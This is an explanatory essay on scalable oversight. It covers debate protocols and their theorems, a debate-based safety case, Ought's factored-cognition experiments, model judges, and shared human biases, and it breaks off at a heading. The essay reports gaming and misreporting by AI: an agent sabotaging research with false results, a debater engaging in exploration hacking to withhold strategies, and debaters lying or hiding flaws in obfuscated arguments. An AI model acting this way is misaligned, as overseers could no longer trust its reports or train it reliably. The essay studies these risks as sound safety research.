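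Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single mistake would overturn the majority, so a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob shows that the argument is this sensitive, and Alice loses without anyone reading a paper, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption.

The measure of sensitivity comes from query complexity theory, where it is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-answer a weight of zero or more. Any set of sub-answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were all wrong must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If the limit ρ is 4, only the first argument passes.

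Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-answers she got wrong are together enough to overturn it, so their combined weight is at least 1, while the weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the chance that he has stayed on a false claim all the way down to H is at least 1/ρᵈ. Bob needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but not which parts are false.

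With three levels and 99 subclaims at each, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice lies about the top claim, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 (1 in 4³) chance of catching the lie. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she was dishonest. Running 191 debates catches a lie with more than 95% probability, and each debate requires at most one human judgment. Alice supplies fewer than 57,000 sub-answers in total. Doubly-efficient debate could use just one human judgment overall, but the debaters' work would grow with the size of the entire tree.

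This makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides, apart from the small chance that a lie survives every repetition. Whatever the other debater does, Alice wins by being honest if the claim is true and she has a suitable argument for it, and Bob wins by following the sampling rule if the claim is false. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question and doesn't require either debater to know the other's strategy.

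The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so it doesn't help with delicate arguments. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, since every step has to be right. Dividing a proof into smaller pieces doesn't avoid the limit. If Alice splits a 32-step proof in half five times, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but the sensitivities multiply to 32, so Bob does no better than he would by picking a step at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

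Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments to get the answer right reliably, even if it sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help it and can question Alice without limit. For ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 58 judgments. The proof works by showing that a checker that makes fewer queries leaves some set of answers mostly unexamined, and that reversing those answers would change the conclusion without the checker detecting it.

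The lower bound assumes that human judgment is a black box and that each question at the bottom is different. If a checker could examine how H arrives at judgments, the bound would no longer apply. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to people, since someone would in effect have to read the code of human judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption might help. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without Bob for some problems. One of their results requires the judgments to follow a special algebraic pattern. The lower bound doesn't assume such a pattern, and human opinions about drug trials are unlikely to follow one.

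### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

All these theorems assume that the debaters play well enough. A central question in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is whether a trained model will do so. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

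The sketch depends on four claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
- In this setting, errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

At a global equilibrium, neither debater could do better with any other policy. If the debaters stop improving, that shows at most that they have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. Buhl and colleagues cite some evidence that training can find a global equilibrium, which is that efficient methods exist for leader-and-follower games small enough to write out as a table. They call this evidence weak because debates between language models are far too large to write out that way.

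How close training has to get to equilibrium depends on the protocol. If ρ is 4, there are three levels, and the developer wants Alice to be right on more than 95% of questions, the main theorem for prover-estimator debate requires that neither debater can gain more than about 0.00004 by changing strategy. The last round alone can be worth up to 1. The theorem also requires Alice to have stable arguments that she can answer on at least 99.996% of questions.

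Even if training gets close to optimal play, it may not stay there. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and, with no more lies to refute, forget how to refute them. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but they knew of no theory showing that self-play reliably converges.

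A model might also keep training from reaching equilibrium by exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never try the objections that would expose a particular kind of lie, and training would then appear to have finished even though he could do better. The safety case needs evidence that neither debater is doing this, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody currently knows how to get it. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. They also assume that exploration hacking is the main way for training to miss the global equilibrium. They call this assumption mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank.

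Li and colleagues' protocol should make part of this easier. When the rule for combining subclaims is as simple as a majority vote, a developer could program Bob's sampling directly instead of training a model to do it, so Bob couldn't hold back. But Alice could still avoid exploring honest strategies. In the three-level example, she might also lose only one debate in 64 because of a lie, so developers would need many debates to give her a clear training signal.

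The third and fourth claims depend more on the setting than on the debate. The developers would keep training the agent on its work while it was in use, and Buhl and colleagues argue that a few bad actions inside an isolated datacentre wouldn't sabotage the research. That argument would fail wherever a single mistake could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues don't think the overall case is strong with current techniques.

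### Agreement with the judge

To support their second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a computation they call M. M expands every possible breakdown of a question into subclaims and queries a simulated human judge about every claim at the bottom. M would take too much computation to run, and it resembles HCH in both this respect and its structure. The safety case has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true.

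The theorems about debate concern only agreement with M. In the protocols built on a tree of subclaims, a claim at the bottom counts as true if H says it is, and the "correct" answer at the top is whatever follows from H's answers by the agreed rules. At equilibrium the debaters give that answer, even if H could never have worked it out alone. If H is wrong about the claims at the bottom, the answer can be wrong even though the theorems still hold.

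For example, suppose H mistakenly believes that it doesn't matter if doctors can guess which patients got the placebo, as long as a machine takes the blood pressure readings. In fact, the doctors might give the other patients more advice about diet and exercise. A debate about whether the trial is sound may come down to this point, and H will side with the debater who says the trial is fine. With more skillful debaters, H would only reach the wrong verdict more reliably. As in distillation, only random mistakes should average out, not shared ones.

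M can also go wrong when every judgment at the bottom is right. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could use a term in different senses in different subclaims. In one subclaim, "dropout" might mean a patient who missed the last visit, and in another, a patient who stopped taking the drug. Each subclaim could be true in its own sense even though the conclusion doesn't follow, and a judge who sees only one of them can't tell that the meaning has changed. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

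Another premise is stability. Training can only approximate M, so most of the conclusions must stay the same when the answers at the bottom change slightly. Buhl and colleagues also leave the evidence for this premise blank, since nobody knows how many of the important questions in AI research have arguments that robust. They also expect that some research judgments, such as which experiment to run next, come from experience with many earlier cases and may be impossible to defend step by step.

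## Does dividing up the thinking give good answers? The experiments

HCH, iterated amplification and most debate protocols assume that people can handle the pieces of a hard question without seeing the whole. This assumption is called the factored cognition hypothesis, and Ought (2018) set up its Factored Cognition project to test it.

Each piece of the task has to be self-contained. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, explains that a person should be able to do one piece of a hard physics problem without even knowing that it concerns physics. Ordinary division of labor is less demanding, since the engineer who designs a car's steering knows it is for a car.

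### What would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis is about what some tree of workers could do with enough calls and good working rules. A single failed experiment can't refute it, because the tree may have been too small or the rules poor. The case against it would be stronger if accuracy stopped rising as trees got deeper, or if well-trained groups kept making the same mistakes. Cost also matters, because if an undivided model gives better answers for the same money, developers will have a strong incentive to use it, whether or not it is safe.

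Ought looked for tasks where success would be more informative than failure. For example, it hoped to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who had little time and hadn't read the book. Success would have been strong evidence that dividing up the thinking can give good answers. But even if no group of volunteers ever managed it, iterated amplification might still work, because a model can answer far more sub-questions than volunteers can.

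### Ten minutes per person

In Ought's first large experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, 103 volunteers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. They started 40 problems and solved four.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because most of the problems probably never got enough turns. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and they had expected the relay to be much slower. One unsolved problem also had an answer that was off by only 0.00000001.

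The longest chain is more worrying. Its 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Ten minutes each wasn't enough to understand the program and find the bug.

One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players noticed this and began spending their turns tidying the notes for whoever came next. But many players were strangers, and some couldn't have solved the problems alone. Goldhaber, who ran the experiment, didn't think it supported strong conclusions about factored cognition.

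Ought (2018) also tried trees, in seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In most sessions they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, with about 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least an hour or two, so the groups finished few questions within a session.

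Ought was confident that these participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" so far, and thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the central difficulty of the problem. The slowdown explains why experiments with people stayed so small, but it doesn't by itself rule out iterated amplification, where a person does only the top level of the tree and the model answers everything below.

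### Dividing up the checking

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people build answers piece by piece to having them judge answers that experts had written. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Ought had also found that building an answer of any interesting complexity took an extremely large tree.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new game, in which a judge has to decide what a music critic thinks of an album but can read at most 650 characters, which is less than the review. Two experts have read the whole review. One gives an honest answer and the other tries to convince the judge of a plausible wrong one, though neither can fake a quotation. The judge may ask up to six questions. Each question gets two rival replies, and a new judge chooses between them in the same way. This continues until some judge decides without asking a question.

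By late 2019, more than 60 participants were putting in a combined total of over 150 hours a week, but Ought still hadn't shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only this particular game. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so several people had to do each piece and vote. The trees were also still too big. One had produced no answer after more than two months, during which 22 people worked on 195 assignments.

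Ought dealt with the large trees by letting the experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest. This makes the game much more like a debate, which also follows a single path. It saves a lot of work, but the result then depends on the honest expert choosing a branch where the dishonest one can be caught.

The last of these experiments, which Ought (2020) describes in detail, used movie reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert also wrote an argument for the claim, and a second expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotations from the review. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

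| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges did better than if they had rejected every claim, which would have been right about 51% of the time, so they could tell some good arguments from bad ones without seeing the whole. But they did almost as well without subclaims (33 correct verdicts out of 51) as with them (34 out of 49), and the hypothesis requires deeper trees to give better results.

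Even these figures are too favorable, because Ought chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the results, and chose them separately for each row. With three other cutoffs, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims was 67%, 59% and 55%. The judges gave widely different estimates for the same step, so a small change in how Ought combined them could reverse a verdict.

The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with quotations in which Ebert calls the activists "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who reads the whole review can tell that the activists are immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the clues are scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quotation contains enough of them to refute the claim.

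Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both were reasonable, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quotation shows that something is missing.

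Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A critic may show that a film is good by describing scene after scene warmly, without ever saying so. A short quotation then looks like weak evidence, even though the whole paragraph is convincing.

The gap in the argument about China would be easy to expose if the second expert could write a sentence of explanation. Scattered evidence is a more serious problem for factored cognition, because someone has to notice that the pieces belong together. In an earlier review of possible designs, Ought worried that a tree could fail even though no one in it made a visible mistake. One idea was to let H retrieve a record of the entire tree and ask other copies of H to examine it. But the copies would also have to examine it in small pieces, so this might fail for the same reason.

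Ought had hoped to eventually test trees five levels deep on whole collections of books, but it ended this line of experiments in late 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped forecasters. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of HCH, later commented under Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the follow-up.

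### Wentworth's argument from real organizations

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks we don't need special experiments to see that dividing up problems works badly, because companies and other institutions do it all the time and have strong reasons to do it well. In his view, one of their main obstacles is credit assignment, which means working out which part of the work caused a success or failure. If a tree of statisticians approves a drug trial that turns out to be flawed, someone has to find out which of a thousand replies led to the mistake.

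Dai was skeptical of HCH for several reasons, but asked how Wentworth could know that it would have this problem too. In a company, everyone has a reason to claim credit and shift blame. Economists' models of why organizations are inefficient depend on people wanting different things, and most of the inefficiency disappears if everyone in the model wants the same thing. The copies in HCH all have the same aims, and their labor is free and unlimited. Dai wanted to know why that wouldn't be enough to avoid the failures of real organizations.

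Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks credit assignment matters at least as much for the information it provides as for the incentives it creates. He also expects copies of a person to keep some bad habits that don't depend on self-interest, such as playing down evidence against their own answers.

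Another participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that each person could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. The arguments mostly stopped. The housemates already trusted each other to be honest, so the price helped mainly by showing each of them how much a risk would affect the others.

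Dai accepted this but pointed out that working out such costs only takes labor, which HCH has in unlimited supply. A third commenter suggested that 90% or even 99% of the copies could organize and check the rest. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do all that work itself, and that designing good incentives and checks seemed about as hard as AI alignment. He agreed that copying people could change a lot, but called HCH "a really terrible way to organize those copies".

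The relay experiment bears on this dispute. Its players all wanted to solve the problem and nobody gained by hiding a bug, yet one wrong line still kept 41 of them from solving it. But the players varied in skill and had only seven hours in total. With unlimited copies of good programmers, we could assign one copy to every line of the program and another to every pair of lines.

Dai's point is therefore strongest for mistakes that someone can recognize from a small part of the work, and weaker for tasks like the movie reviews, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. Unlimited labor would let copies examine every combination of sentences, but someone would still have to combine their reports into a judgment of the review. Neither side offered a way to test how often important questions are like the movie reviews.

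### Debates with human and AI debaters

A judge in a debate usually reads the whole exchange, so debate experiments are only a partial test of factored cognition. They mainly test whether the honest side tends to win. In the OpenAI trials that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, people argued about physics problems, and the main discovery was obfuscated arguments. The trials were more useful for finding loopholes in the rules than for measuring how often judges got the right answer.

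*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) measured this using reading comprehension. People debated difficult questions about passages that the judge hadn't read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations. For comparison, other judges talked to a single expert, who defended the right answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single expert.

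Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Again, only the debaters could read the passage. Human judges got 88% of the questions right and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is encouraging because training a debater to win will make it more persuasive whether or not that helps the judge.

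In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues extended the tests from reading comprehension to subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat the single expert on every task when that expert had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat a judge working alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results of this comparison were mixed when everyone had the same information.

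Li and colleagues cite these three studies as "some evidence" that debate helps certain limited judges, which seems fair. Hiding a passage conveniently gives the debaters an advantage, but it also lets them settle many disputes with a quotation. A medical statistician reviewing a drug trial has an advantage in skill, and often can't prove a point to a layperson by quoting a sentence. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results come from the tasks that are more like the statistician's. The models in these studies were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact percentages matter less than the comparison between tasks.

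A related method has since become part of large-scale training. Li and colleagues point to work by Shao and colleagues (2025) on mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. This work shows that developers can train models on arguments about arguments. However, most questions about research or policy have no standard as clear as the validity of a proof, which doesn't depend on the critics' judgments.

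### Using an AI in place of H

The experiments with people were slow and expensive, and any large version of amplification or debate would use a model to predict most of the human judgments. Ought tried an early version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. The system divided factual questions into parts, searched Google for each part, and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, it chose the same next step as a person 15% of the time.

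Current models are much better at dividing up tasks, but it is less clear whether they can stand in for a person's judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals that a model had written. For each of 92 pairs of these proposals, a model had to pick the one a researcher preferred. Other researchers agree with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, which is barely above chance for a test of this size. The other models did no better than chance.

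The human scores also show how hard it is to say what H's judgment is. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, then discussed them in pairs and could change their scores. Researchers agreed with members of the other pair about which proposal was better 53% of the time before the discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, and even then it was 68%. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also requiring a large difference between the two scores.

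This is a problem for a procedural target as well as for the benchmark. If H is "an experienced safety researcher", then for most of these proposals the target depends heavily on which researcher the developer picks. A model could imitate one of them perfectly and still disagree with another about half the time.

Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to research. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points. If every H in a tree is the same model, they will all share such biases, and a vote among them won't correct them.

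A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. More thinking did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. But each player in the relay also had ten minutes, and amplification depends on what H can do in periods that short. A fairer objection is that in amplification H could also ask for help.

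Models also differ from researchers when they write the proposals themselves. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals using only the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published the following year. The models chose similar broad directions, but their concrete approaches were far from matching the researchers'.

Yet models can be very good at research itself. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. They designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did the programming. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with less than half the computing time, but the size of its lead is uncertain because there were only eight tasks.

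The two results are compatible because they measure different things. In TasteVal, a model runs an experiment, sees the result and tries again, and its final score doesn't depend on whether a person would have made the same choices. TASTE tests whether a model can predict what a particular person prefers, with no results to learn from. A developer who only wants good experiments can use the better experimenter, but training towards H's deliberation requires a model that judges as H would, and being better than H at research doesn't provide that.

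## How well-meant deliberation can end in bad answers

The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner asks whether HCH would give good answers to questions such as how to design a safe AI if H were capable and well-meaning and developers could copy H perfectly, so that no model had to guess how H would judge. In his version, each copy has about two weeks, the tree is finite, and the only precaution is a set of instructions on how to divide up problems. He thinks HCH could fail either because people are too bad at the task or because their messages drift into patterns that persist whether or not they are true.

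### Patterns that repair themselves

Steiner calls a set of messages an attractor if it is small compared with the set of all possible messages and people who read one message from it tend to write another. One of his examples is very sad text. If a very sad question leads H to write very sad questions, the sadness passes down the tree from one copy of H to the next. The process can still end, because a sad copy may answer without asking anything. Attractors can also be good, since a carefully reasoned answer may help its reader reason carefully.

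Answers coming up the tree are harder to analyze than questions going down. A copy's first question depends only on the question it received, because it has not yet seen any replies. Its answer also depends on every reply, and Steiner thinks that almost no small set of replies would make H write something similar regardless of the question. He therefore speaks of probable attractors, which usually reproduce themselves but can break. If a pattern has a 10% chance of breaking at each level, it survives ten levels 35% of the time and eventually dies out. If that chance starts at 10% and halves at each level, the pattern has about an 81% chance of never breaking.

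A pattern lasts only if it can recover from small changes. cousin_it's "universal answer", which brainwashes its readers into repeating it, probably wouldn't last, because a copy who got a few words wrong might stop it from working. A mood or a point of view survives paraphrase, since readers fill in what the writer left out. Steiner therefore expects the strongest attractors to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11". These attractors can also arise without an enemy designing them. An input that fools an image classifier rarely turns up unless someone searches for it, but people come up with catchy slogans and grievances all the time.

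Steiner suggests four kinds:

- Framings of a problem, which keep H thinking along one line although a different prompt would have started H on another.
- Persuasive ideas, such as an argument that everyone should be working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems too important not to pass on.
- Emotional style, as with the sad text.
- Slippery slopes, where H gradually abandons a sensible rule. H may have resolved to send only relevant material, and then meet a hilarious joke or a seductive conspiracy theory.

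Only the slippery slopes seem bad in themselves. The others can still make answers worse, because messages last by appealing to their readers, and people find many false things appealing. After enough levels, the copies may be reading messages quite unlike the ones H normally reasons well about. Steiner calls these ideas "pure speculation" and wonders whether anyone has data on how moods pass along a chain of people.

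### A framing passed through four levels

In an invented example, a health insurer asks HCH whether to pay for a new blood-pressure drug. The first statistician happens to see this as a question of value for money, and asks what the drug costs per year of healthy life it adds. A second copy of the statistician looks up the price, $500 a year, and asks how much healthy life a year of treatment adds. A third copy asks a fourth how much healthy life patients lose to strokes, and calculates that a year of treatment adds 0.02 healthy years. The drug therefore costs $25,000 per healthy year. The insurer usually pays up to $50,000, so the first statistician recommends paying.

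Suppose the fourth copy adds that many patients hate taking the drug because it makes them dizzy. The third copy has to report a number, so it subtracts 0.002 healthy years for the dizziness. The cost rises to about $27,800 and the recommendation stays the same. The remark could have led someone to ask whether patients want this treatment, but because of the framing it became a small correction, even though every copy did its job properly.

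If the insurer had asked whether paying for the drug would be fair, the first statistician might have started by asking which patients are worst off. A copy might have named the people waiting for dialysis, and the final advice might have been to spend the money on them. The statisticians would have worked just as carefully on that question. Requiring H to always try two framings would help, but H would still have to think of the second one.

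### Identical minds, narrow messages and luck

People outside HCH get stuck in framings too. Steiner thinks HCH makes this worse because it is a psychological "monoculture". An argument that convinces one copy will probably convince the rest, whereas the members of a committee may react differently. He expects this to make attractors larger, longer-lived and stranger.

The messages between copies also carry very little information. A statistician who sleeps on a problem wakes up with the same memories, doubts and half-formed hunches, but a copy can pass on only what it writes down. That message is also supposed to be an answer, whereas the statistician can resume work the next day without having reached one.

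These problems are worst for questions that require philosophical progress. If H starts in an unproductive frame of mind, so does every copy, and H will interpret their replies in that same frame of mind. Steiner points out that people rarely make much philosophical progress in two weeks. H could try to escape by asking the copies for arguments that might transform H's outlook, but Steiner expects the replies to be mostly attractors.

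A wider search for arguments can hurt, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the copies find 1,000 arguments for changing H's mind, of which 10 are good. Each good argument has a 50% chance of persuading H, and each bad one has a 2% chance. H will find about 25 persuasive, about 20 of them bad. Someone who hears only five such arguments in a lifetime has an 88% chance of being persuaded by none. H could ask other copies to look for mistakes in the 25, but they will tend to be fooled by the same arguments.

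Steiner concludes that HCH is "highly subject to philosophical luck", meaning that the answer depends heavily on the outlook H starts with. One commenter agreed with much of this but thought ordinary incompetence was a more likely problem than harmful ideas, since HCH is in effect a giant bureaucracy. Nobody has tested either claim on a large enough tree. Ought's experiments were far too small, and they measured whether answers were correct rather than tracking patterns in the messages.

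### Would our own research do any better?

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that people doing research are in much the same position. If we could plausibly find a solution to the alignment problem, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of us would find it too. If the imitation is bound to end in a bad answer or a strange attractor, so is our own research.

Kosoy listed several ways the parallel could fail. The imitation might work differently from us, for example because each copy has only two weeks, though a copy could spend one week learning what others have done and the other making progress. Kosoy agreed that dividing up the thinking is a big difference, and would rather avoid it. In her alternative, the AI imitates people directly and asks a real person whenever plausible predictions of what they would do disagree. Reliable imitation might also be harder than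 a method that refers to human values explicitly, since an imitator has no way to distinguish which features of a person matter. Finally, the imitation might be developed too late to be useful, or be influenced by a hostile AI, a risk that Kosoy later decided she had underestimated.

Steiner accepted that ordinary thinking has attractors too, but replied that HCH is still worse because its minds are identical and the messages between them are narrow. Kosoy suggested imitating a whole group, perhaps the entire AI safety community posting on a forum. She also said that each copy doesn't have to produce a finished answer. H can ask for the most useful thoughts that a chain of 1,000,000 people could have about a subject. Each person asks for the thoughts of a chain one person shorter, then tries to improve on them. Each person in this relay inside HCH still has to absorb the notes they receive,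 and Kosoy granted that some intuitions would be lost.

The parallel is less convincing for science, because researchers run experiments that can prove them wrong, while a tree of people reading and writing needs someone outside to run them. The parallel holds up better for moral philosophy, which has few such tests. This isn't very reassuring, because it may only mean that we are as likely to go wrong as HCH is.

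### Biases that every judge shares

Training can cope with a lot of random error. Neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Yudkowsky objects that human raters make regular, predictable errors, which don't average out.

A debate in which everyone argues honestly has the same weakness if every judge shares a false belief. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, proposed a partial remedy in the UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that H is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions. If the debate puts a marked question to H, Bob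 can replace H's answer with any answer he likes. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win at equilibrium only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors up to that size.

Suppose H believes it doesn't matter if doctors can guess which patients got the placebo. Bob marks the questions about guessing and answers them himself. Alice then loses unless she can defend the trial in another way, perhaps by showing that the doctors gave all the patients the same advice about diet and exercise. Bob doesn't have to prove, or even know, that H is wrong about the guessing. But Alice also loses when H is right, if her case depends on that judgment.

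The share of questions that H gets wrong is undefined until someone specifies how often each question comes up. Developers could count the questions people normally face, but trained debaters may steer H towards very unusual questions, and the small share that H gets wrong could include most of those. Developers could instead count the questions that trained debaters actually ask. They can observe these questions, but they would still be assuming that H gets nearly all of them right.

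A commenter described how Bob might abuse the rule. Suppose the debate is about whether one computer program ever halts, and the share is measured across all possible programs. The answers that bear on this program are then such a tiny fraction of the total that Bob can rewrite all of them. Similarly, if the total covers all of medicine, Bob could rewrite every answer about the blood-pressure trial.

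The commenter also asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with H's. One suggestion in reply was to check H against larger and more expert teams with more time. This would reveal mistakes that more effort can correct, but not biases that the experts share. The other suggestion was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This sets ε by how much protection is possible while debate stays useful, and H's true error rate might be higher.

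*Can we trust the judge* proposes building known cognitive biases into the debaters' training and modeling the judge with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish true from false from their tendency to say "true". This could help with biases that psychologists have already described, whereas Irving's rule is for errors whose location is unknown.

Replacing H with a model may make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research will produce systematic errors that nobody detects. Training leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and models that share weights and training data may make more correlated mistakes than people do. According to the version posted on a forum, existing methods such as debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated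 evidence.

Ignoring correlation can cause enormous errors. Suppose a reviewer is nine times as likely to approve a sound trial as an unsound one, and half of all trials are sound. If ten independent reviewers approve a trial, the odds that it is sound are about 3.5 billion to one, but if all ten are copies that always give the same verdict, the odds are only nine to one.

### Moral and political questions

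A philosophy PhD student who studied HCH suggested telling H to decline political questions as too dangerous. Wei Dai asked whether this meant giving up hope that AI could help moral and social progress keep up with technology. The student said it did for the time being, because people reason so badly about politics, and that HCH should first help build a better AI, which could help with politics later. Until then, AI would speed up technical work but not the thinking about how to use it, which was Dai's worry.

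Dai also doubts that most people would deliberate about morality the way these proposals require. Moral philosophers, and Dai himself, suspect that their values may be mistaken and want to reason about them, but he argues, drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, that most people adopt the moral views that earn respect in their group. One of Storr's examples is Marie Stopes, a birth-control campaigner, eugenicist and anti-Semite whom *Guardian* readers voted Woman of the Millennium. A tree of copies of someone like her might produce a more elaborate defense of eugenics. Kosoy thinks that people's real values are largely genetic and that status mostly affects which values they profess. If so, H might be more honest with copies than in public, but Dai asked what evidence there was for Kosoy's theory.

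Gut feelings might stop some bad conclusions. cousin_it considered reflection the dangerous part, and gave the example of a grand theory that calls for killing a class of people even though this feels wrong. Dai answered that instincts developed in a narrow range of situations. For example, if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious, it would be hard to tell by instinct whether a player may switch it off after saving it, or whether it matters that identical creatures are living in another copy of the game. Dai later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other.

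Dividing the work among copies weakens instinctive horror as a check on bad plans. A copy asked to calculate how many trains are needed to move two million people has no reason to be horrified, because it doesn't know why anyone wants to move them. Only the copies near the top see the whole plan, and only after many others have carefully worked out the details.

Another commenter hoped that the people who supervise an AI could be trained out of such failings. Christiano replied that iterated amplification involves people in two separate roles. Developers can carefully choose and prepare the people who train the AI to reason helpfully, but other people will use the finished AI to get what they want, and developers can't replace those users with wiser people. Christiano suggested studying what corrupts human values and building AI that is better at helping people work out what they want. Dai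 thinks solving the problem requires a breakthrough in understanding how to deliberate about values, one convincing enough that everyone eventually agrees with it. This is very demanding, since philosophers have rarely agreed on anything so fundamental.

A model in the role of H might be worse at this than a person. Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes an AI trained to be certain that it should share human values. It might suppress any philosophical argument that challenges that certainty, or claim to be uncertain about ethics in general without applying the doubt to its own values.

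### Why the end point of reflection should count

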